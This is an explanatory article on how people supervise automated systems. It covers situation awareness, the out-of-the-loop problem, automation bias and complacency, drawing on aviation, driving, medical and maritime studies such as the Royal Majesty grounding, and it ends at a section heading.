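# Situation awareness and automation bias in people who supervise automated systems

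## What does supervising an automated system involve?

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Pilots do this when flying on autopilot, as do nuclear power station operators, ships' officers using automatic steering, nurses using infusion pumps and drivers of cars with automatic lane-keeping. The system handles moment-to-moment control, but the person remains responsible for intervening. Most of what researchers know about this work comes from human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, and much of it comes from aviation.

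Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Verplank set out the concept in 1978. In *Automation*, Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into six functions: planning what the machine will do, programming it, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from the experience. He doubted that a single theory could cover all six, because together they draw on attention, memory, communication and decision-making, among other things. He compared the attempt to building one model of "management".

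Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* ("What Is Supervisory Control?"), explains that there are usually two layers of computing between the supervisor and the aircraft or plant. One computer converts the supervisor's instructions into commands and puts the signals that come back into readable form. The other is close to the machinery and makes continuous corrections. The supervisor therefore knows the machinery largely through what the first computer displays.

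### A flight on autopilot

Suppose air traffic control instructs the pilot of a small aircraft to fly due west, a heading of 270°. The pilot turns a knob to 270 and engages the autopilot's heading mode. A component called the flight director uses the aircraft's current heading and bank angle to compute the direction and size of the turn, then sets a bank angle, usually 30° or less. Small motors then move the control surfaces.

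*Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives six steps for a pilot using an autopilot. The pilot specifies the desired track, engages the mode and reads the indicator panel to confirm that it has engaged, checks that the aircraft is following the track, checks that the autopilot is using the right navigation source, and stays ready to fly by hand. The last step is to either leave the autopilot alone or switch it off. Pilots who tried to help by pushing on the controls have caused autopilots to adjust the aircraft's trim to its limit, and in more than a few cases the aircraft went out of control and crashed.

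Most of the items on that list are checks, because an autopilot carries out its settings literally. In heading mode, it ignores the route the pilot programmed earlier, and according to the FAA it will hold the selected heading "until fuel starvation". If the pilot sets a climb steeper than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

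For airliners, Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022) distinguishes selected guidance, in which the crew sets each target directly, from managed guidance, in which the aircraft follows a flight plan, including speeds and altitude limits, that the crew programmed beforehand. Under managed guidance, the targets can change in mid-flight without the crew changing them, so the crew has to keep track of the plan as well as the aircraft.

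An airline crew also divides the work. One pilot at a time is the "pilot flying", who controls the aircraft's path. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) counts that pilot as controlling the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off. Every pilot on the crew must know the current path and the desired one, and must be able to fly the aircraft by hand. The guidance warns airlines that policies dealing only with how to use the automation can shift responsibility for the path onto the machine. Airlines used to call the other crew member the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA promoted "pilot monitoring" instead, reasoning that it makes more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing.

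Lapses in monitoring are harder to notice than lapses in flying, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) points out. A pilot whose attention slips during a landing finds out at once, but a pilot who stops watching the autopilot usually doesn't, because the aircraft levels off at the programmed altitude anyway. The guide also reports on 188 incidents at one large US airline. Two-thirds of the monitoring errors happened while the aircraft was climbing, descending, approaching or landing. The pilot monitoring eventually caught the resulting error in a third of the incidents, and air traffic control caught it in another third. These figures suggest that crews cannot count on catching their own lapses, but they don't show how often monitoring fails, because analysts had picked out these reports for their monitoring failures.

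### What the supervisor has to know

Fighter pilots reportedly used the phrase "situation awareness" before researchers did. In 1988, Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, formally defined it as perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. She treats these as three levels, each building on the one before. Her definition is still the most widely cited.

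A descent shows all three. Air traffic control has cleared an aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet, and the autopilot is in vertical speed mode, which holds a constant rate of descent.

- **Perception:** the pilot reads 6,000 feet on the altimeter, a descent of 1,000 feet a minute and the mode indicator "VS".
- **Comprehension:** the pilot understands that this mode holds a rate, that nobody has set an altitude at which the autopilot should level off, and that levelling off is therefore the pilot's job.
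- **Projection:** the pilot foresees that in one minute the aircraft will descend through 5,000 feet and keep going.

A pilot could read every number correctly and still miss the danger, because no instrument in this example shows a fault. The pilot needs to be aware of both the state of the aircraft (its height and speed) and the state of the automation (which mode is on and what that mode will do).

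To understand what the numbers mean, a person needs a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works that they use to explain and predict what it does. People build mental models through training and experience, and these models last longer than situation awareness, which changes from minute to minute. A pilot who wrongly believes that heading mode follows the programmed route will expect a turn that never comes, even while looking at an accurate display.

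Such gaps are common even among professionals. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, many pilots poorly understand some autopilot modes, partly because training emphasizes pressing the right buttons over understanding the system. Experience can also mislead pilots, because two otherwise identical aircraft can have very different autopilots. The FAA cautions that a pilot who relies on a mental model learned in one may therefore wrongly predict what the other will do.

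### How much of the work the machine does

"Automated" covers a wide range of arrangements. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that a machine can take over work at four stages, which roughly match the steps a person goes through in dealing with a problem. A hospital patient who develops a severe infection can illustrate them:

| Stage | What the machine does | What the staff still do if automation ends here |
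|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measures pulse, temperature and blood pressure and sounds an alert when they become abnormal | Work out what is wrong |
| Analysing it | Combines the symptoms into a likely diagnosis | Decide on a treatment |
| Choosing an action | Recommends a drug and a dose | Give the drug |
| Carrying it out | Delivers the drug through an automated infusion pump | Watch the patient and the pump, and step in |

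Within each stage, the machine can have more or less authority. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels, from fully manual work to full automation. When a doctor is choosing a treatment, for example, a program with little authority lists several drugs and leaves the choice to the doctor. One with more authority selects a drug and orders it unless the doctor objects. At the top of the scale, the program selects and orders a drug without consulting anyone.

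Authority can be divided differently between people and automation at each stage of a task. A hospital can automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment entirely to a physician, or it can have a physician's diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of drug.

Researchers combine stages and levels into the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, given the stages it covers and its authority within each. The degree is a ranking and has no unit of measurement. If everything else stays the same, adding a later stage or giving the machine more authority within a stage raises the degree. Some systems cannot be ranked against each other, such as a program that diagnoses with full authority but offers no treatment advice and one that leaves the diagnosis to the doctor but lists possible drugs.

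Cockpit automation can also separate choosing an action from carrying it out. When a pilot uses the flight director without the autopilot, the flight director computes the right pitch and bank and displays them as bars on the screen, and the pilot steers by hand to match. This can increase the pilot's workload, because the pilot has to both program the computer and fly the aircraft. According to the FAA, a common error with this equipment is losing track of whether the autopilot is following the bars or the pilot is supposed to be doing so, which can leave nobody flying the aircraft.

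### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act without them, as when a nurse must confirm a dose before an infusion pump delivers it. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The pilot of an aircraft on autopilot is on the loop for most of the flight.

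*Out of the loop* has two meanings, and writers do not always say which they mean. In policy discussions, particularly about weapons, it describes a machine that acts with no person able to intervene. In human factors, it describes a supervisor who is present and formally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing. The out-of-the-loop problem, which experimenters have studied since the 1970s, is that people perform more slowly or less well when they must take over from automation after only monitoring it.

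A person assigned to supervise an automated system can stop paying attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, wrote in 2016 after trying the company's Autopilot driving system. He had grown so comfortable with it that he became absorbed in emails and calls and drove past his exits, even though he knew the system required an attentive driver.

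Kahn and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" broadly enough to include drivers like McNeill, and they conclude from cases in driving, aviation and missile defence that having a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. Distinguishing people in the loop from people on the loop makes it easier to see why. A nurse who must confirm each dose is prompted to think about it, but may not. A driver on the loop gets no such prompt until something has gone wrong, and sometimes gets none even after that.

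Two terms describe how a supervisor can rely too heavily on a machine. Automation bias means giving an automated aid's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants, which can lead the supervisor to miss a problem or follow bad advice. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. Kahn and colleagues treat reduced vigilance as part of automation bias, and the two often occur together. But a doctor can be biased without being complacent if she studies every recommendation closely and still defers to the computer against the evidence of her own examination. Telling her to check more often would not help much.

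### Three ways for supervision to fail

A supervisor can lose track of what the automation is doing. When it changes mode or reaches the limit of what it can handle, the supervisor has to work out what has been happening before responding. The better the automation usually performs, the less practice the supervisor gets at this.

A supervisor can also know the readings without seeing what can be done. After an engine failure, a pilot may have the correct height, speed and position on the screen but urgently need to know which runways are within gliding distance. Psychologists use the term "affordance" for an action that a situation makes possible for a particular agent. Landing on a short grass strip is an affordance for the pilot of a light aircraft but not for the pilot of an airliner. Most instruments show measured values, and the pilot has to work out the affordances from them, often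 when there is least time to do it.

The people responsible for a system can understand it differently. The manufacturer of an infusion pump may assume that a nurse will check every dose. The hospital may have bought the pump to reduce checking, and the nurse may believe that the pharmacy has already checked the dose. Each could give a sensible account of how the pump works and why it is safe, but a wrong dose could still reach the patient.

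## Why do people lose track of a system they are watching over?

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She called the consequences the "ironies of automation". Many later experiments on supervisory control test parts of her argument, and researchers had cited her paper about 1,800 times by late 2016.

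In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argues that designers automate a plant because people are slow and make mistakes, but they can only automate what they can specify in advance. Operators whom the designer considered too unreliable for the easy work must therefore handle the harder tasks that remain, including faults that nobody foresaw.

The operator also has to watch the automation. The company bought it because it controls the plant better than a person does, often by weighing more measurements in less time. An operator can't check such decisions one by one and can only judge whether the results look reasonable, which requires knowing what reasonable results look like.

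People learn how a system behaves, and keep track of what it is doing, by operating it. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people learn it by trying something and seeing what happens. Operators who control a process by hand also know what it has been doing for the past hour and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge observed that they came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A person who takes over from failed automation has no such time to prepare. This happened to the crew of Air France 447 when their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

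The most reliable automation may require the most training, because it gives operators the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant relied on skills they had learned from manual control, which their successors would lack. She did not measure how much people lose, or which losses do the most damage.

### What happens to someone who only watches

People get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth used a task modelled on radar watch duty to show that people start to miss more signals within about half an hour. This differs from complacency because a tired supervisor may look at the screen on schedule and still miss what is on it.

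Watching also demands less thought than choosing. In a 1978 experiment, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf found that people remember words better when they have to produce them than when they only read them. Similarly, a supervisor who approves a route that a computer picked may read all the relevant facts without comparing the alternatives, and so may understand the situation less well than someone who had to choose the route.

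Automation can also remove physical cues that something is wrong. In February 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel increasingly to one side. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the effort this took. The crew were watching their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered it.

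Some of the cues that automation removes can be restored. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched simulated self-driving vehicles and drones. They rated their own awareness higher when a vibrating vest indicated where hazards were coming from, and they didn't report a higher workload. But the experiment had no condition in which people controlled the vehicles manually, so it can't show how much of the awareness lost to automation a vest would restore.

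A supervisor can also be wrong about which mode the automation is in. For example, a pilot may forget having selected a mode, or the autopilot may change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem, which they called mode error, in highly automated cockpits. Their papers include "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", in the 1994 proceedings *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce.

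On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, two descent modes looked much alike because pilots set both with the same knob and window. In one mode, "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. In the other, "3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at approach speed. In January 1992, an A320 approaching Strasbourg descended far too steeply and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. French investigators couldn't establish for certain what the crew had done, but they thought that confusion between the two modes was a likely explanation.

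These problems need different remedies. Shorter shifts might help with failing vigilance, but a well-rested pilot can still misread a mode.

### Which of these explains the slow takeover?

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to separate the explanations in an experiment published in 1995. Their participants made navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. Endsley and Kiris varied how much the program did. Some participants worked without it, and some received recommendations but chose for themselves. For others, the program chose but needed their consent to proceed. For another set of participants, it proceeded unless they vetoed its choice. The rest only watched while the program made every decision.

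When the expert system failed and everyone had to decide unaided, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, and intermediate levels of automation did less harm than full automation.

Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness to passive processing, largely because they could rule out the alternatives. The screens showed the same information at every level of automation, so lost feedback could not explain the difference. Participants had no other task to distract them. They could also report the basic facts, which Endsley calls perception, about as well with automation as without it, and they should not have been able to do so if their attention had lapsed. Their scores fell on questions about what the facts meant,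 which Endsley calls comprehension.

This is good evidence that passive processing alone can slow people down. It is little help in judging how much vigilance matters on a ten-hour flight, because participants worked on a simple task in a laboratory session. They also had not spent years building the skills that Bainbridge expected people to lose.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing what they called the lumberjack effect, the idea that more automation helps people while it works but hurts them more when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

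The experiments had measured very different things, from the time needed to identify a fault to the accuracy of a decision, so the team compared rankings. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. For each pair of conditions in an experiment, one checks whether the condition with more automation also had the better performance. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

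An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs of degrees to compare. If performance is better at the higher degree in two pairs and worse in the third, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A tau of 1 means performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means it got worse with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
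| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.242 |

The first three averages were statistically significant, and the one for workload narrowly missed. The pattern fits the lumberjack effect, but tau shows only how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. A designer can't learn from it whether people need one extra second or one extra minute to recover. The team also counted two conditions as tied unless the original experimenters had found a significant difference between them, so a small experiment could easily be counted as showing no effect.

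Onnasch and colleagues then looked for the point at which automation does the most harm. They proposed that it lies between automation that only analyses information and automation that also selects an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this point, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever manual recovery is a serious concern.

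The advice is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured manual performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both. The team also found the boundary by searching the data after the main analysis, so the pattern is more likely to be due to chance.

An earlier experiment only partly fits the proposed boundary. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) gave 30 people a fast-changing control task and varied who monitored, who generated options, who chose and who carried out the choice. People recovered worst from failures when the machine had been carrying out the actions, which agrees with the advice to keep them involved. But they had higher situation awareness and less work when the machine made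 the choice, whereas the proposed boundary implies that handing over the choice should have lowered their awareness.

The awareness result in the meta-analysis has a further weakness. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Some experimenters tested awareness by asking participants about the situation. Others only recorded errors, such as missing a problem that the automation failed to flag or following its bad advice, and Onnasch and colleagues counted these errors as signs of lost awareness. This makes part of the explanation circular, because if following bad advice is the evidence that someone has lost awareness, lost awareness can't also explain why they followed it.

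### Does it happen to experts?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent about 20 years studying operators in realistic simulators, doubt that these results apply to complex work. In their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The other four gave the lumberjack effect little support. Airline pilots performed better with more automation, air traffic controllers showed no difference on any measure, and military personnel routing drones did worse in routine work. Three of these four experiments measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed.

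That is more an absence of evidence than evidence against the lumberjack effect, because only the air traffic control experiment had measured manual performance after a breakdown, which the effect should impair.

Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether engineers can use a ranking of automation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone present had found levels of automation helpful, and nobody had. Several airlines had dropped policies based on rigid levels, because pilots can switch the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle on and off in combinations that don't fall into a single order. These complaints about the ranking are fair, but a pilot could lose track of such a mixture just as easily.

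In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power plant operators doing realistic work in a full-scale control room simulator. A computerized system helped crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, with four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual work. When a valve then failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse, and their awareness scores were higher. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

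Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who included three of the meta-analysis's four authors, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection was that a valve in the plant had failed while the computerized procedures kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions.

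They also objected to the awareness test, which asked operators how important various plant measurements were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each group, the study might have missed a real difference. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight. The study also lacked a measure of routine performance, although the 2018 article had listed a result for one.

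The objection about the valve is hard to answer because, without a failure of the automation, the study could not show that experts recover from such failures as well under high automation as under low. But the reply didn't supply the missing evidence from experts either, and Wickens and colleagues accepted that the question remains open for real workplaces. Settling it would require a study in which experienced crews run a realistic plant and the aid itself fails.

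### Drivers who look away

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on the road and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. When the automation was on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do something else, such as use a phone. Their mental workload didn't differ significantly from when they drove manually.

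On average, the drivers' workload did not fall when they supervised the car instead of driving it. This counts against the idea that supervisors lose track because the machine leaves them too little to do. The drivers may have filled the time with other tasks, or supervising the car may have taken about as much effort as driving it.

The average also hides much disagreement. In one road study of 16 people, experienced users of the automation rated driving with it as easier, yet participants responded more slowly to a test signal while it was on, which researchers usually read as a sign of higher workload. The length of the drive may also matter. Among 71 people who drove for 160 minutes, response times increased faster with the automation on. In a simulator study, responses were slower under automation after 40 minutes. In a third study, however, responses sped up over time only when the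 automation was on.

Familiarity with automation seems to encourage drivers to do other things. In two of the road studies, people who already knew the system spent more time on secondary tasks when it was driving. Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at the moment of takeover, so their results show that drivers look away more, but not how well they take back control. Glancing at a phone on an empty motorway carries little risk unless the car stops following its lane at that moment.

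### Does the skill itself fade?

Most of these studies last minutes or hours, but Bainbridge's prediction about fading skills concerns months and years. A colonoscopy study gives some of the more direct recent evidence on that prediction.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published data from four Polish centres that had introduced such software in late 2021. They looked only at examinations done without the software, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

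The result is worrying because all the doctors were experienced, but the study was observational. It compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the software, so other changes between autumn and winter, such as in the mix of patients or the workload, could account for some of the difference. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software to point things out. If so, a few weeks without it might restore their performance, whereas a real loss of skill would take retraining.

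### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. The following night it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs how experienced officers, who checked their position every hour, failed to notice that the ship was off course.

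About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate at its connector. Investigators couldn't establish the cause, though the cable ran through an area where people sometimes walked. The GPS unit lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning doesn't allow for wind and current, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest.

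The unit signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch. From then on, its small screen showed "SOL", meaning it had no satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The officers knew what these codes meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The unit had a connection for a louder external alarm, but nobody had attached one.

The autopilot kept steering by the false positions. The Raytheon GPS unit sent a status code marking them as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to detect the code. The company had assumed that any device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only positions from satellites.

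The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded if its own dead-reckoning position differed from the GPS unit's position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS unit was also using dead reckoning, the autopilot was comparing two estimates based on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed all the way to the shoal.

The officers had reason to think their position was good when no alarm sounded. When the GPS had lost its signal on earlier voyages, the map on the radar screen had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded. They had learned to treat the alarm as the sign of a bad position and had stopped checking the GPS screen for its status. The NTSB called this a primary/backup inversion, a term from Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry's 1980 work on cockpits. It compared the case with the 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit, in which the crew had apparently relied on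 a warning system instead of checking the flaps themselves.

On the evening of 10 June, the officers had several chances to discover the error:

| Time | Available evidence | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | A second navigation system, Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land | Plotted the ship's position from the GPS |
| 6:45 pm | A radar target where they expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer assumed it was that buoy without seeing it. It was probably another one, far to the west |
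| About 8:30 pm | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action |
| 9:45 pm | The next buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |
| Soon after 10:10 pm | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and took no action |
| 10:20 pm | The ship suddenly veered | The second officer switched to manual steering, five minutes before the grounding |

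The second officer later said he had reported seeing the missing buoy because he had checked the GPS and it showed the ship on track. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two, because by then the difference would have been hard to miss. A depth alarm could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to 0 metres for harbour instead of the usual 3.

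The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, which is about the length of the whole voyage. Counted from the first loss of the signal, the time was roughly 33 and a half hours. A printer at the back of the bridge recorded the fault for almost all of that time, listing courses of 197° and 000° while the ship was steering about 336°.

The NTSB attributed the missed signs to passive monitoring, but the officers plotted a position every hour, and the captain kept visiting the bridge to look at the chart. The chart, the radar map and the autopilot all depended on the same GPS unit, so comparing them could not reveal a GPS error, however often the crew did it. The officers needed to know that the GPS could change mode and keep producing believable positions, and the captain seems to have understood this no better than they did.

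None of the four officers had worked with an integrated bridge system before joining the ship. The second officer had received three weeks of training on the job, with no simulator sessions and no exam. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, but also their training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. STN Atlas had already warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had proposed automating the supervision as well.

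## Why do people accept automated advice that is wrong?

The officers of the Royal Majesty overlooked a failed GPS signal partly because they had come to expect an alarm. This was an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows automated advice that other available evidence contradicts. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug that a program recommends even though the patient's chart records an allergy to it.

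### An experiment with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. For half of the students, a computer announced these events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

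The flights contained 100 events. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (no aid to follow) |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
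| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The gap in missed events makes the unaided students look somewhat better than they were, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

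The students with the aid did better overall, although a press account, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), treated the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. A student who obeyed the computer every time and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, almost exactly the aided students' average. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious the errors are, since reporting a waypoint late is a nuisance but missing an engine warning could be fatal.

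The students underestimated the computer, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in it does not explain why they followed it. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second person did not reduce errors either. Pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. The second member of each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which may have mattered a good deal, because having other work to do turns out to be an important factor.

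### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people miss more failures when automation performs consistently. Their participants steered, managed fuel and monitored engine gauges that automation handled. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and rose or fell every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures.

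When monitoring was the only task, the difference disappeared, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, and missed them only when steering and fuel management competed for their attention. The fading vigilance that Mackworth found in radar watchers does not easily explain this, because his watchers got worse even though watching was their only task.

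In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. A supervisor with several jobs shifts attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. The supervisor then misses problems the automation fails to flag (omission errors) and follows its bad advice (commission errors). Because the automation is usually right, people learn over many uneventful shifts that checking was unnecessary. Noticing a failure can make them check more again, at least for a while.

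A failure of attention can lead a supervisor to accept wrong advice, whether they never look at the gauge or look at it without taking in what it shows. Inattention explains less well why a doctor would defer to a computer against her own careful examination, since she had the evidence and gave it too little weight.

### When does it make sense to skip the check?

Nobody can check everything, so skipping a check is not necessarily a mistake. Checking a piece of advice is worthwhile if

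p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error gets through and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a program errs once in 1,000 cases, and a check takes one minute and always finds the error. Someone who checks every case works 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, for each error found. Checking is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does more harm than the loss of 17 hours of work. A clerk should therefore skip the check if a misfiled expense claim takes half an hour to correct, but a pharmacist should check every case because a tenfold overdose is easily worse than 17 lost hours. If the check finds only half the errors, the threshold doubles to about 33 hours.

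Errors are rarely spread evenly across cases, which makes selective checking attractive. Suppose that 0.1% of all cases contain an error, each check takes a minute, and a fifth of the cases are unusual but contain nine-tenths of the errors. The chance of an error is then 0.45% in an unusual case and 0.0125% in an ordinary one. On average, checking saves time if an error would lose more than about 222 minutes in an unusual case or 8,000 minutes in an ordinary one. If an error would lose a day's work, a sensible supervisor would check every unusual case and skip the others.

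Supervisors seldom know how often a program is wrong. To be 95% confident that it errs no more than once in 1,000 cases, a person would have to check about 3,000 cases in a row without finding an error, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. A person who has stopped checking also won't find out if the error rate goes up.

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators sample their instruments, used similar reasoning to challenge the research on complacency. In a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki and another in 2003, he argued that people are complacent only if they check less often than an optimal observer would. Even an optimal observer sometimes has to look away and will miss a fault that appears then, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that people fall below it. The 1993 experiment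 measured how many failures people missed but did not establish how often they should have checked.

Parasuraman and Manzey replied that later experiments had measured checking directly. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had people manage a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Participants had to open each reading to see it, so the experimenters could count the checks. The experimenters also knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. Participants typically opened fewer readings than they needed, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less.

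This answers only part of Moray's objection, because opening all the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis is not always worth the time. If people were expected to open them every time, the clerk would likewise have to check all 1,000 expense claims.

In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid did not steer significantly better than the students without it. They should have if they were sensibly saving their attention for the joystick, which took most of it. The checks they skipped needed only a glance, so this looks more like a bias than a sensible trade-off, although nothing serious was at stake and the students may have been content with a decent score.

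Alberdi and colleagues (2009) also argue that calling an error "over-reliance" assumes its cause. They study omission errors with alerting systems, including programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images. If the program is any good, a film with no marks is less likely to show cancer. Suppose one film in 100 shows a cancer, and the program marks 90% of films with cancer and 10% of films without. An unmarked film then has about a 0.1% chance of showing cancer, down from 1%. A radiologist who looks at it less suspiciously is using the evidence properly, but will still miss some of the cancers that the program missed. Alberdi and colleagues warn that people who blame over-reliance tend to prescribe training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

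A reasonable policy will therefore lead to some omission errors, but commission errors are harder to excuse when the contrary evidence is on the same screen and takes a second to read.

### Does expertise protect people?

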